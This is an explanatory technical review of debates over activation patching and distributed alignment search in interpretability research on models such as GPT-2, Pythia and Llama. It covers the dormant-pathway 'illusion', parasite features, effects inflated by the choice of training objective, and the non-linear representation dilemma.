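A linear patch can mislead even when the feature has a good linear encoding. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) trained a direction in one layer of GPT-2 small. Patching along this direction shifted the model towards the wrong one of two names, but patching the entire layer did not. They concluded that the patch worked through a dormant pathway, and called the result an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) got similar measurements but disagreed that the result was an illusion.

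### The task and its circuit

The sentence "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Predicting this name is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in about 99% of test sentences.

Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. After earlier heads detect the repeated name, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token. The signal means roughly "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name". Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The layer 8 MLP sits between those four heads and the name movers, but the signal can bypass it through the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that this MLP contributes little.

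To change the signal, Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. If the source sentence begins with "John and Mary" and repeats John, its signal marks the first name as the one to ignore. Patching that signal into a base sentence that begins with "Mary and John" should make the model ignore Mary and answer "John".

### A network with three hidden units

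The argument is easiest to follow in a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The unit h₂ would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table shows the results of patching different parts of the hidden layer.

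| Part patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0). The patch therefore turns a difference in h₁ into a change in h₂, which never changes on natural inputs. The output is 5, as if the researcher had patched h₃, although h₃ is still 1.

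For a direction (cos α, sin α, 0), the patch moves h₂ by 4 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°. A search that optimizes for a larger effect therefore tends toward an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its output weights map their activations to a vector of only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space, which form the nullspace of the output weights, therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

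Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the layer 8 MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A 100% reduction makes the two logits equal on average, and a larger one makes the wrong name's logit higher.

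They then ran the nullspace check by splitting each direction into a part that later weights map to zero and a remaining part, and patching along each separately. If the direction represents the feature faithfully, patching along the remaining part alone should produce most of the effect. If the patch works like the diagonal in the toy network, removing the part mapped to zero should destroy the effect, because that part supplies the variation.

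The table gives the reduction in logit difference, with the share of sentences in which the patched model predicted the wrong name in brackets.

| What is patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
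| Only the part that later weights ignore | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the right name, while patching one direction inside it reduced the difference by 46.7%. The average difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, so this reduction would leave odds of about 6 to 1. Most of the reduction disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that the output weights ignore.

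The activations show the same pattern. Sentences with the two name orders were clearly separate along the ignored part of the MLP direction but differed much less along the rest. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the toy network predicts. On ordinary sentences, the MLP's output barely affected which name the name movers attended to, but after the patch it had a strong effect.

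These results came from names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not in the DAS training data, so the direction was not simply overfitted to particular sentences. Using more dimensions did not solve the problem. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its 100 basis vectors into the ignored part and the rest, and patched the larger subspace that contains all 200 vectors. The reduction fell to 17%. In the toy network, this is like patching h₁ and h₂ together, which gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Patching both units prevents the patch from turning a difference in one into a change in the other.

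### A direction that passed

The residual-stream direction passed the check, but the check had to be adapted because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can be read by at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a direction as ignored if it could not directly affect where three of the name movers attend. This is an approximation, which may be why patching the ignored part still had an effect of 13.9%.

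Other evidence supported this direction. Makelov and colleagues separately calculated which direction would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other, and its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions. They also found that only the heads Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal wrote different values to the learned direction for the two name orders.

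The location of the patch also matters. The residual stream at the last token contains everything that earlier layers have written there, so no earlier component can send a signal around a patch at that position, but a signal can easily bypass an MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking the result by more than its effect on the output.

### Why such directions should be common

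Suppose an early attention head sends a feature to a later one through the residual stream, and an MLP between them plays no part in the task. The MLP still reads the residual stream, so its neurons will usually vary with the feature, including along directions that don't affect its output. Its output weights can also write in any direction of the residual stream, so some pattern of neuron activity would write the feature. Patching along a combination of these two kinds of direction makes the MLP seem to carry the feature.

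If this is right, the MLP's weights should hardly matter. Makelov and colleagues tested this using a second MLP with random weights that produced outputs of similar size. They trained a direction in the random MLP, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than patching the original MLP direction did. The random weights contained no learned information about names, so the patch's success reflects the MLP's position in the network more than what it computes.

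### Changing where the Eiffel Tower is

GPT-2 XL, a larger model, showed the same pattern when recalling facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate MLP direction for each of 40 pairs of facts. For example, patching along one direction from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" was meant to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The learned directions often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP activation, or only the part that affects the MLP's output, had almost no effect.

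This helps to explain a puzzle about editing facts. An editing method called ROME changes an MLP's output weights from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits can work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues proved that every patch along one direction has an equivalent edit. Let u be the activation for the Eiffel Tower and u′ the one for the Colosseum, and choose

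a = ((u′ − u) · v)Wv, with b · u = 1

When the edited layer receives u, it outputs Wu + a, the same output as the patched layer. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway, so its success does not show that the layer stored the fact. This is not a problem for someone who only wants to change the answer, because an edit is supposed to alter the model.

Makelov and colleagues also started from ROME edits and looked for interventions on a single direction that had nearly the same effect. They found close matches in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the ignored part of each direction, the interventions all scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model gives the new answer a probability of 100%.

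### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu and colleagues start from the idea that networks spread features over many neurons. The activations that real inputs produce usually occupy only part of the available space. That part need not be perpendicular to the directions the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually overlap with them. On this view, such an overlap is a fact about the network's geometry, not evidence of an error.

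They support this by applying the nullspace check to h₃, the only unit in the toy network that carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. By this calculation, h₃ fails the check.

The 20% figure comes from using a vector of length less than 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original experiments rescaled these vectors, and they expect rescaling to strengthen their point. But patching along the rescaled vector (0, 2, 1)/√5 moves the output all the way to 5, so h₃ passes.

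The correction does not fix the check in the toy network, because after rescaling the diagonal has the same remainder as h₃ and also passes. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Neither version of the check favors h₃, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not a general test of whether a direction is faithful.

They also question whether h₃ has any special status. Using the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the perpendicular direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 as new coordinates, the same network computes

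y = x − x + x

The diagonal supplies the first term and h₃ the last. Changing either from 1 to 5 makes the output 5, so both are equally good places to intervene on the network's copy of the input. Makelov and colleagues concede in their paper that, in another set of coordinates, the diagonal alone carries the signal and h₃ becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

Wu and colleagues also raise three objections to the experiments on GPT-2:

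- The patched MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in the logit difference can also mean very little. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest going to the other name, the difference has halved but the prediction has not changed.
- The separation of the two name orders along a direction is only a correlation, so it cannot show which part of the direction causes the effect.
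- Each factual-recall direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. DAS could succeed by learning to return the source's answer, which reveals nothing about how the model recalls facts in general.

### What the two sides disagree about

They hardly disagree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues trained their own directions and got an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also agree that MLP directions that look misleading should be common, and that this MLP contains hardly any information about the order of the names. They found that the information emerges mainly in layer 8's attention block. The accuracy was about 11% at the layer's input, 48% at the attention output and 69% at the layer's output.

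The MLP direction probably has an effect that needs explaining, though this is disputed. The example with nearly equal probabilities does not describe GPT-2, which normally favours the right name by a wide margin. Makelov and colleagues add that circuits often spread one signal over several components, so three effects of this size together would reverse the prediction. But a researcher who looked only at interchange intervention accuracy would not have been misled in this case, because it was only 4%.

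The objection about factual recall is fair if the experiment is supposed to represent normal use of DAS. It matters less for the comparison with ROME, which also changes one fact at a time. The objection about correlations is right in general, but the effect of removing the ignored part was measured by intervention, so it does not depend on correlations.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Patching the whole MLP has little effect, but the layer could contain two subspaces that each carry the name order and cancel each other, like the first two terms of x − x + x. Patching only one subspace would stop them from cancelling. On this view, the learned direction reveals real structure that patching the whole layer misses.

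Makelov and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot rule this out, but consider it unlikely. The same structure appears with random weights, and it would be surprising if strong features routinely cancelled almost exactly. This possibility would also mean that every MLP between two communicating heads takes part in the task, but the circuits researchers have found usually involve only a few components.

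Makelov and colleagues' argument also assumes that the boundaries between components matter. In the toy network, any choice of coordinates is as good as another, but in GPT-2, coordinates that made the MLP direction carry the signal would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. They object to this mixing because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

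Makelov and colleagues have the better case about what GPT-2 does on ordinary sentences. The MLP direction can control the name, but nothing suggests that the model normally uses it that way. Wu and colleagues make a weaker claim, that a network and an algorithm can match under a chosen set of interventions, and they accept that several algorithms or locations may pass the same test. Their claim can be true of the MLP direction even if the model doesn't normally use it.

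The two groups were also in close contact. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and write the reply, had given feedback on the original forum post, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, and then co-authored the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### What later work adds

*Parasite Features* partly agrees with both sides. It agrees with Wu and colleagues that using directions the next layer ignores is not necessarily a fault, but argues that a patch is unfaithful when it joins two directions that the model does not connect. The dormant pathway is a special case of this problem, which also includes patches that link unrelated features.

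*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* makes a similar distinction between harmless and harmful departures from natural activations. Patching the toy network's diagonal causes both. Moving h₁ from 1 to 3 is harmless because nothing downstream depends on it, while moving h₂ from 0 to 2 is harmful because it activates a pathway that the network never otherwise uses.

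*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned directions with whole-state patching. It proves that, for small enough changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If the effects added exactly in GPT-2's MLP, the rest of the activation would have an effect of about −55%, since 46.7 − 54.7 = −8.

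The proof also helps explain why DAS finds such directions. Suppose the source input changes the activation only along one direction, and the output depends only on a perpendicular one. Whole-state patching then has no effect, but patching along the diagonal between them does. DAS was trained here to increase the effect on the logit difference, so training would favor that diagonal.

Comparing the sizes of the effects does not settle the dispute, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge. In the three-unit network, patching the diagonal has exactly the same effect as patching everything, so the comparison gives no sign of a problem. In GPT-2, patching the residual-stream direction that passed the nullspace check has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). The direction's effect may be partly inflated even though the model does use it to carry the order of the names.

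## Learned linear directions that pass intervention tests for the wrong reason

The direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in GPT-2's MLP worked through a dormant pathway, but two papers from November 2026 describe how a linear patch can mislead without one. *Parasite Features* shows that a learned map can join two properties that a model keeps separate, such as the gender of a subject and the number of its verb. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why patching one learned direction often changes the output more than patching the entire activation, and why the larger effect is not stronger evidence.

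### When gender seems to control the verb

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, not gender. Suppose a researcher proposes that a language model continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model follows this rule, so a test of it should fail.

Suppose a model's activation at the subject holds two numbers. The first is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The second is −2 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones. Later layers output "are" if the second number is above 1 and "is" if it is below −1, and they ignore the first number when choosing the verb. The activation is (−1, −2) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman", and the model continues both with "is".

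A linear alignment map can read from one direction and write along another. Patching one coordinate of such a map gives

h′ = h + (r · (h_source − h)) w

where r is the direction the patch reads and w is the direction it writes. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2). If "woman" is the source and "man" is the base, the difference is (2, 0). The patch reads 2 and adds (2, 4), which gives (1, 2), and the model outputs "are". With source and base exchanged, the patch gives (−1, −6) and the model outputs "is". Both results match the invented rule.

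In the paper's terms, the gender axis is a discriminative direction for gender. This is a unit vector with a threshold δ such that every activation with the property has a dot product above δ with the vector, and every activation without it has one below −δ. The number axis is a steering direction, which means that the output shows one behaviour whenever the activation's dot product with it is above some threshold, and the alternative behaviour whenever the dot product is below minus that threshold. A map has found a parasite feature if it uses differences along a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction, although the two directions operate independently in the model.

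It is hard to define when a model processes two properties independently, but the paper offers two conditions that should normally be enough. The first is that the properties are conceptually distinct and causally unrelated in the data, as gender and verb number are. The second is that moving the activation along the discriminative direction does not shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, because a model can process related properties separately or compensate for an interaction between them, so calling a feature a parasite is partly a judgement.

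Ordinary DAS uses rotations, which force r and w to be the same direction. If that direction is at an angle α to the gender axis, the patch from "woman" to "man" changes the second number by 2 cos α sin α. This is at most 1, half the difference between the two gender values, so the second number stays at or below −1 and the model never outputs "are". A rotation would succeed if the gender values were −4 and 4, because it could then move the second number by 4, from −2 to 2.

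A general linear map doesn't need such a large difference because it can amplify a small one, but it also amplifies variation within each gender. Suppose the values for women differ from one another by up to 0.2, and the map writes along (1, λ). Patching one woman into another can then change the second number by up to 0.2λ. This change must stay below 1 to leave "is" unchanged. Any λ between 1.5 and 5 meets both requirements. The paper proves general versions of both results, so restricting the map to rotations makes parasites harder to find but does not exclude them.

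### Agreement and addition

The researchers tested maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, then applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates. The patch then swaps one of the two resulting coordinates. For comparison, they also trained ordinary one-dimensional rotations.

For the gender rule, they trained each map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 new ones. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best rotation typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 8, and the best of the more flexible maps by about 17. The flexible maps also had consistently stronger effects in Pythia 1B, the main model in the experiment. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation multiplied the odds by about 13 and the best flexible map by about 12. For comparison, a flexible map trained on real number agreement in Pythia 1B multiplied the odds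 by about 74.

The paper leaves open why rotations did so well in GPT-2 Medium. It mentions that they may have found parasites too, which seems likely because English has no such rule.

The gender-rule parasite is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that rule, but addition is a more worrying case. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, hypothesised that language models add two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, by adding the ones digits, carrying a one if the result exceeds 9, and including it when adding the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the models do this, replacing only the carry in the first sum with the second sum's carry of zero should produce 81.

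Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations did not reliably produce this change. *MIB* had warned that the models might contain no carry variable. The more flexible map did produce the change on held-out sums and worked best at layer 20. Based on intervention accuracy alone, a researcher could have reported that the model carries the one and that rotations were too restrictive to show it.

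Further tests suggest that this would have been wrong. The researchers retrained the map so that the difference between sums with and without a carry would change the answer by a number other than 10. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. A carry in school addition never adds 3 to the answer, so the map must be able to connect the carry signal to changes unrelated to carrying.

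Deleting the two dimensions that the original map used reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. Self-repair could have compensated for some of the damage, according to the paper.

Finally, they moved prompts to points across the learned plane and recorded how the answers changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other separated the changes of +10 from those of −10. In the same test on actual subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

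These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since it could be encoded nonlinearly. But the carrying may already be done by layer 20. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model has computed the total of a sum by about layer 18, so a direction that changes the answer by 10 could simply be shifting that total.

Testing on new examples does not expose a parasite, because the connection between the two directions holds on those examples too. In another experiment, a map learned to use a sentence's topic to control the sentiment Llama assigned to it. For example, a patch from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into a similar sentence about a concert was meant to make Llama more likely to call the concert sentence negative. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, such patches multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37.

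### How a parasite differs from a dormant pathway

Unlike a dormant pathway, a parasite can combine two directions that the model uses on natural inputs. The model in the example could use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses number to choose the verb in every ordinary sentence. Checking for directions that later layers ignore would therefore miss the parasite. A search for off-distribution activations could also miss it, because "The women" would produce the same activation as the patch, (1, 2).

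Patching the whole state does expose this parasitic direction. Copying the entire "woman" state into "man" gives (1, −2), and the model still outputs "is", whereas the learned patch changes the verb.

### A part with more effect than the whole

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". A direction's score is the logarithm of the factor by which patching along it multiplies the odds of the source sentence's answer over the base sentence's. The benchmark takes the highest score from any part of the sentence in each layer and averages these scores over layers.

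In Pythia 1B, DAS had the highest average score at 10.74, compared with 3.66 for linear probes, 3.17 for the difference between the two class averages and 0.03 for random directions. DAS was also the only method trained on the effect of the patch. To measure how much this mattered, Arora and colleagues replaced the right answers with arbitrary words, so that "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". After they subtracted the scores on these control tasks, DAS fell to 3.34, below the probes' 4.24.

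The benchmark also lists scores for whole-state patching, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS typically scored 2.1 to 3.1 times as high, depending on model size. The gap is much larger in some individual results. In one task, a sentence that begins with "No consultant" should continue with "ever", and one that begins with "The consultant" should continue with "never". Pythia 14M gets this right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so whole-state patching scores only 0.10, yet DAS scores 5.50.

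The code for the published comparison mistakenly swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this in the five smallest models, the scores for probes and class averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching. Retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching.

Another well-known example is weaker evidence that a learned direction can have a larger effect than the full activations. In 2024, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that patching a single sentiment direction in Pythia 1.4B produced 109.8% of the effect of changing a film review from positive to negative. Their code patched the direction at every token position in a layer. Replacing all the activations at those positions must give exactly 100%, because the later layers compute everything from them. Tanyel and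 Ayvaz repeated the experiment from three random starting points and got an average of 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The direction's effect was not reliably above 100% in any of the seven models they tried. The case that learned directions can exceed the effect of the full activations therefore rests on the many other comparisons.

### Why the parts add up

Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, and let Δ = h_source − h be the difference between the two activations. If changes are small enough, moving the activation by v changes z by about w · v, where w is the gradient of z. Whole-state patching moves the activation by Δ, so its effect is w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the activation by (d · Δ)d, so its effect is

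e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. The difference Δ is the sum of its components along them:

Δ = (d₁ · Δ)d₁ + (d₂ · Δ)d₂ + … + (dₙ · Δ)dₙ

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

w · Δ = e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(dₙ)

The effects of the perpendicular parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2.

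Ordinary geometry can produce this result even if no mechanism in the rest of the activation works against the first part. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 4.9), and a researcher patches along d = (0.775, 0.632).

| Part patched | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Along d | (0.6, 0.49) | 3 |
| Perpendicular to d | (0.4, −0.49) | −2 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |

The source and base activations have the same second coordinate, but patching along d changes it because d is tilted toward that axis. The patch leaves out the perpendicular part of the difference between source and base, which would cancel this change. The output is very sensitive to the second coordinate, so this small artificial change produces most of the effect.

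The direction d lies halfway between Δ and w, and no other direction has a larger effect. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest effect as a multiple of the whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In this example θ is 78.5° and the multiple is 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the corresponding angle at the final activation in 13 models, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7°, which would allow a multiple of about 3.3. At 90°, the whole has no effect but d still has one, as in the simplest dormant pathway.

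The derivation is only approximate for large changes. It works well at the final activation, where the predicted effect of whole-state patching was typically within 4% of the true effect in every model except one that limits its logits. Earlier in the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at thousands of sites, mostly because the patch changed where later tokens attended.

### Changing only the training objective

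DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so training favours tilted directions like d. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last token's final activation, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input.

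| Training objective | Effect as a multiple of whole-state patching |
|---|---|
| Make the source's answer as probable as possible (cross-entropy) | 1.64 to 3.00 |
| Match all the next-token probabilities of the source run | 0.91 to 1.06 |
| Match the effect of changing the input (squared error) | typically within 3% of 1 |

The ranges cover the models' median results. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations.

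One rival explanation is that whole-state patching also copies irrelevant differences between the sentences, which might push the model back towards its original answer. In *CausalGym*, for instance, paired subjects can differ in noun as well as number, as with "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that differed only in number. The median effect of DAS on the new pairs was 1.20 to 2.14 times that of whole-state patching, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times on the original pairs, so the difference in nouns did not cause DAS's larger effect.

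They compared the two methods at 18,221 sites in six smaller models, where each site is a part of a sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. When they instead trained DAS to match the whole-state effect at each site, the results stayed close to that effect. This shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the target the researcher sets. It does not show that the new directions are more faithful, because DAS was trained to produce that match.

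Patching along a single direction can exceed the whole-state effect even when the direction is not trained. Over most of the tasks, patching along the average difference between classes gave 0.88 times the total whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times. The excess therefore comes from the choice of direction, and training is one way to arrive at such a direction.

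Attention accounts for much of the excess inside the network. A learned patch can make later tokens attend to the patched word more than whole-state patching does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns fixed, 58% of the excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

### What to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned patch:

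1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Inside the network, also measure how much the site adds when another part of the sentence is patched with it, and use the larger figure.
2. Divide the learned effect by this figure. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
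3. If the learned patch has an effect but whole-state patching has no clear positive one, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. This check requires no training and uses at most five patched runs per test pair.

The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5 0.5B reading a review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." The source is a negative review, or the roles of the two reviews are swapped. An effect of 1 means the intervention has the same effect as changing the whole input.

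| Site | Whole-state patching | DAS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 |
| Last token, final activation | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | none |

A researcher who saw only the DAS results would conclude that "cherished" at layer 10 is far more important than "sweet" at layer 2, but whole-state patching gives the opposite order. The low ratio for "sweet" is not evidence against DAS, because the whole-state figure can include an effect that the site has only in combination with another part of the sentence.

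The check doesn't always overturn a published conclusion. Arora and colleagues had used DAS to trace how Pythia 1B decides between "any" and "some" after subjects such as "No athlete" and "The athlete". They concluded that the information passes from the word "that" to an auxiliary verb and then to the main verb, and whole-state patching shows the same path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS also had an effect at the first word, "No" or "The", that was 1.1 to 1.4 times that of changing the input. Whole-state patching reached at most 0.06 there, so the DAS effect at the first word is almost entirely excess.

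Interchange intervention accuracy can miss this problem, because two patches that change every answer as predicted both score 100%, even if one pushes the model three times as far. An inflated direction can also score higher than whole-state patching if whole-state patching gets some answers wrong. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, nonlinear maps beat ordinary DAS, but they may have done so by adding more excess rather than by locating the variables better. The sum rule does not apply to nonlinear maps, but researchers can still compare them with whole-state patching at the same site.

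### What whole-state patching leaves open

Whole-state patching can serve as this reference because it assumes nothing about how the model encodes a feature. It copies the entire activation, so it transfers a feature equally well whether the model encodes it as a direction, a circle or an onion representation. It also has no learned map, so training can't enlarge its effect.

Copying activations from another input can still create unusual combinations when it replaces only part of a layer. In Pythia 410M, replacing the activations at two words of a film review produced about 120% of the effect of changing the whole review. The later layers received a mixture of activations from two reviews, which may be why the effect was larger than that of either complete input. Used as a reference, copying measures the effect of the activations at that site in that context, which may differ from their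 effect in an ordinary run.

Copying a whole activation from one input to another also cannot identify which variable the model uses, because it copies everything that differs between the two inputs. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 and 20 + 61 = 81 both end in 1, and the original tens digits add up to 8 in both, so the carry is the only intermediate value in the school method that differs. If the model computes a carry, copying the whole activation from the second sum into the first, late enough in the network, should change the answer to 81. But the answer would also change to 81 in a model that never computes a carry, because a late activation already contains the answer.

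A parasite that subtracts 10 also gives 81, so its effect here would be no larger than that of whole-state patching, and the check would not flag it. With 18 + 11 as the source, the comparison is even less useful, since copying everything should give 29 when the hypothesis predicts 81. Controls that test an impossible rule, such as a carry that adds 3 or a pronoun task with the answers "dog" and "give", are more informative in this case. If the method also succeeds on those, its success on the real hypothesis is weak evidence for it.

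A probe can sometimes show that a subspace represents a different variable from the one it was thought to represent. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* used DAS to find a subspace in three chat models that seemed to represent whether an arithmetic statement was true, since patching it could correct the models' wrong judgements. On new examples, one probe recovered the truth from this subspace no better than chance, but another recovered the model's own prediction perfectly. The subspace represented the answer the model was going to give, whether or not it was right.

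## Untrained networks that appear to implement an algorithm

Linear alignment maps can't isolate every variable, as the onion encodings in small recurrent networks showed. Nonlinear maps might remedy this, but allowing any invertible function makes the test too permissive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task then counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained flexible maps that reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

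### The theorem and its five assumptions

The theorem covers patches whose values come from runs on real inputs, including runs that already contain a patch. For any algorithm and network that meet five conditions, some invertible map makes every such patch produce the output the algorithm predicts.

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and digital images.
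2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation would make the network produce that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

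Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition, assuming exact arithmetic. The third condition can fail in principle because some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first, though this seems rare in practice.

The fifth condition is needed because applying the map and then its inverse leaves an activation unchanged, so no map can correct the answers a network gives without a patch. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to untrained networks, and the evidence about them is purely experimental.

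### Building such a map by relabelling

Suppose the input is two bits, a and b, and the task is to answer "yes" if they are equal. The proposed algorithm stores v = a and then compares v with b. The network uses a different method and has already computed the answer by the layer we are studying. Its activation at that layer holds two numbers. The first is an arbitrary label for the input, and the second is the answer, stored as 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Later layers use only the sign of the second number.

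| Input (a, b) | Activation | Answer | Code under the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | yes | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (2, −1) | no | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (3, −1) | no | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 1) | yes | (4, 4) |

The map turns each activation into a code with two coordinates, one for v and one for everything else. Either coordinate is enough to identify the whole input.

Patching v from the input (1, 0) into the input (0, 0) combines the first coordinate of the code (3, 3) with the second coordinate of (1, 1), which gives (3, 1). No input has this code, so we can choose which activation it stands for. With v = 1 and b = 0, the algorithm predicts "no", so we pick an unused activation that leads to "no", such as (5, −1). There are twelve mixed codes like this one. If each gets its own unused activation with the sign that the algorithm requires, every patch succeeds and the IIA is 100%.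 Any one-to-one pairing of the remaining points completes the map.

The map compares a with b, and no layer after this one does. The map's twelve choices amount to a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions. We could make the same network "implement" an algorithm that stores b first just by changing some of the signs in the map.

A rotation can't do this. Patching v from (1, 1) into (0, 0) should give "no", and so should the reverse patch. The second number starts at 1 in both activations, so both patches have to lower it. But swapping source and base reverses the change a linear patch makes, so the two patches can't both lower the number.

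The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The map gives each natural activation a different number in every coordinate. The mixed codes can still be listed, like the inputs, but the activations that lead to any one output fill a region of space and are too numerous to list, so there is always an unused activation for each mixed code. The spare coordinate in each layer records earlier variables, so the map can also account for patches made in earlier layers.

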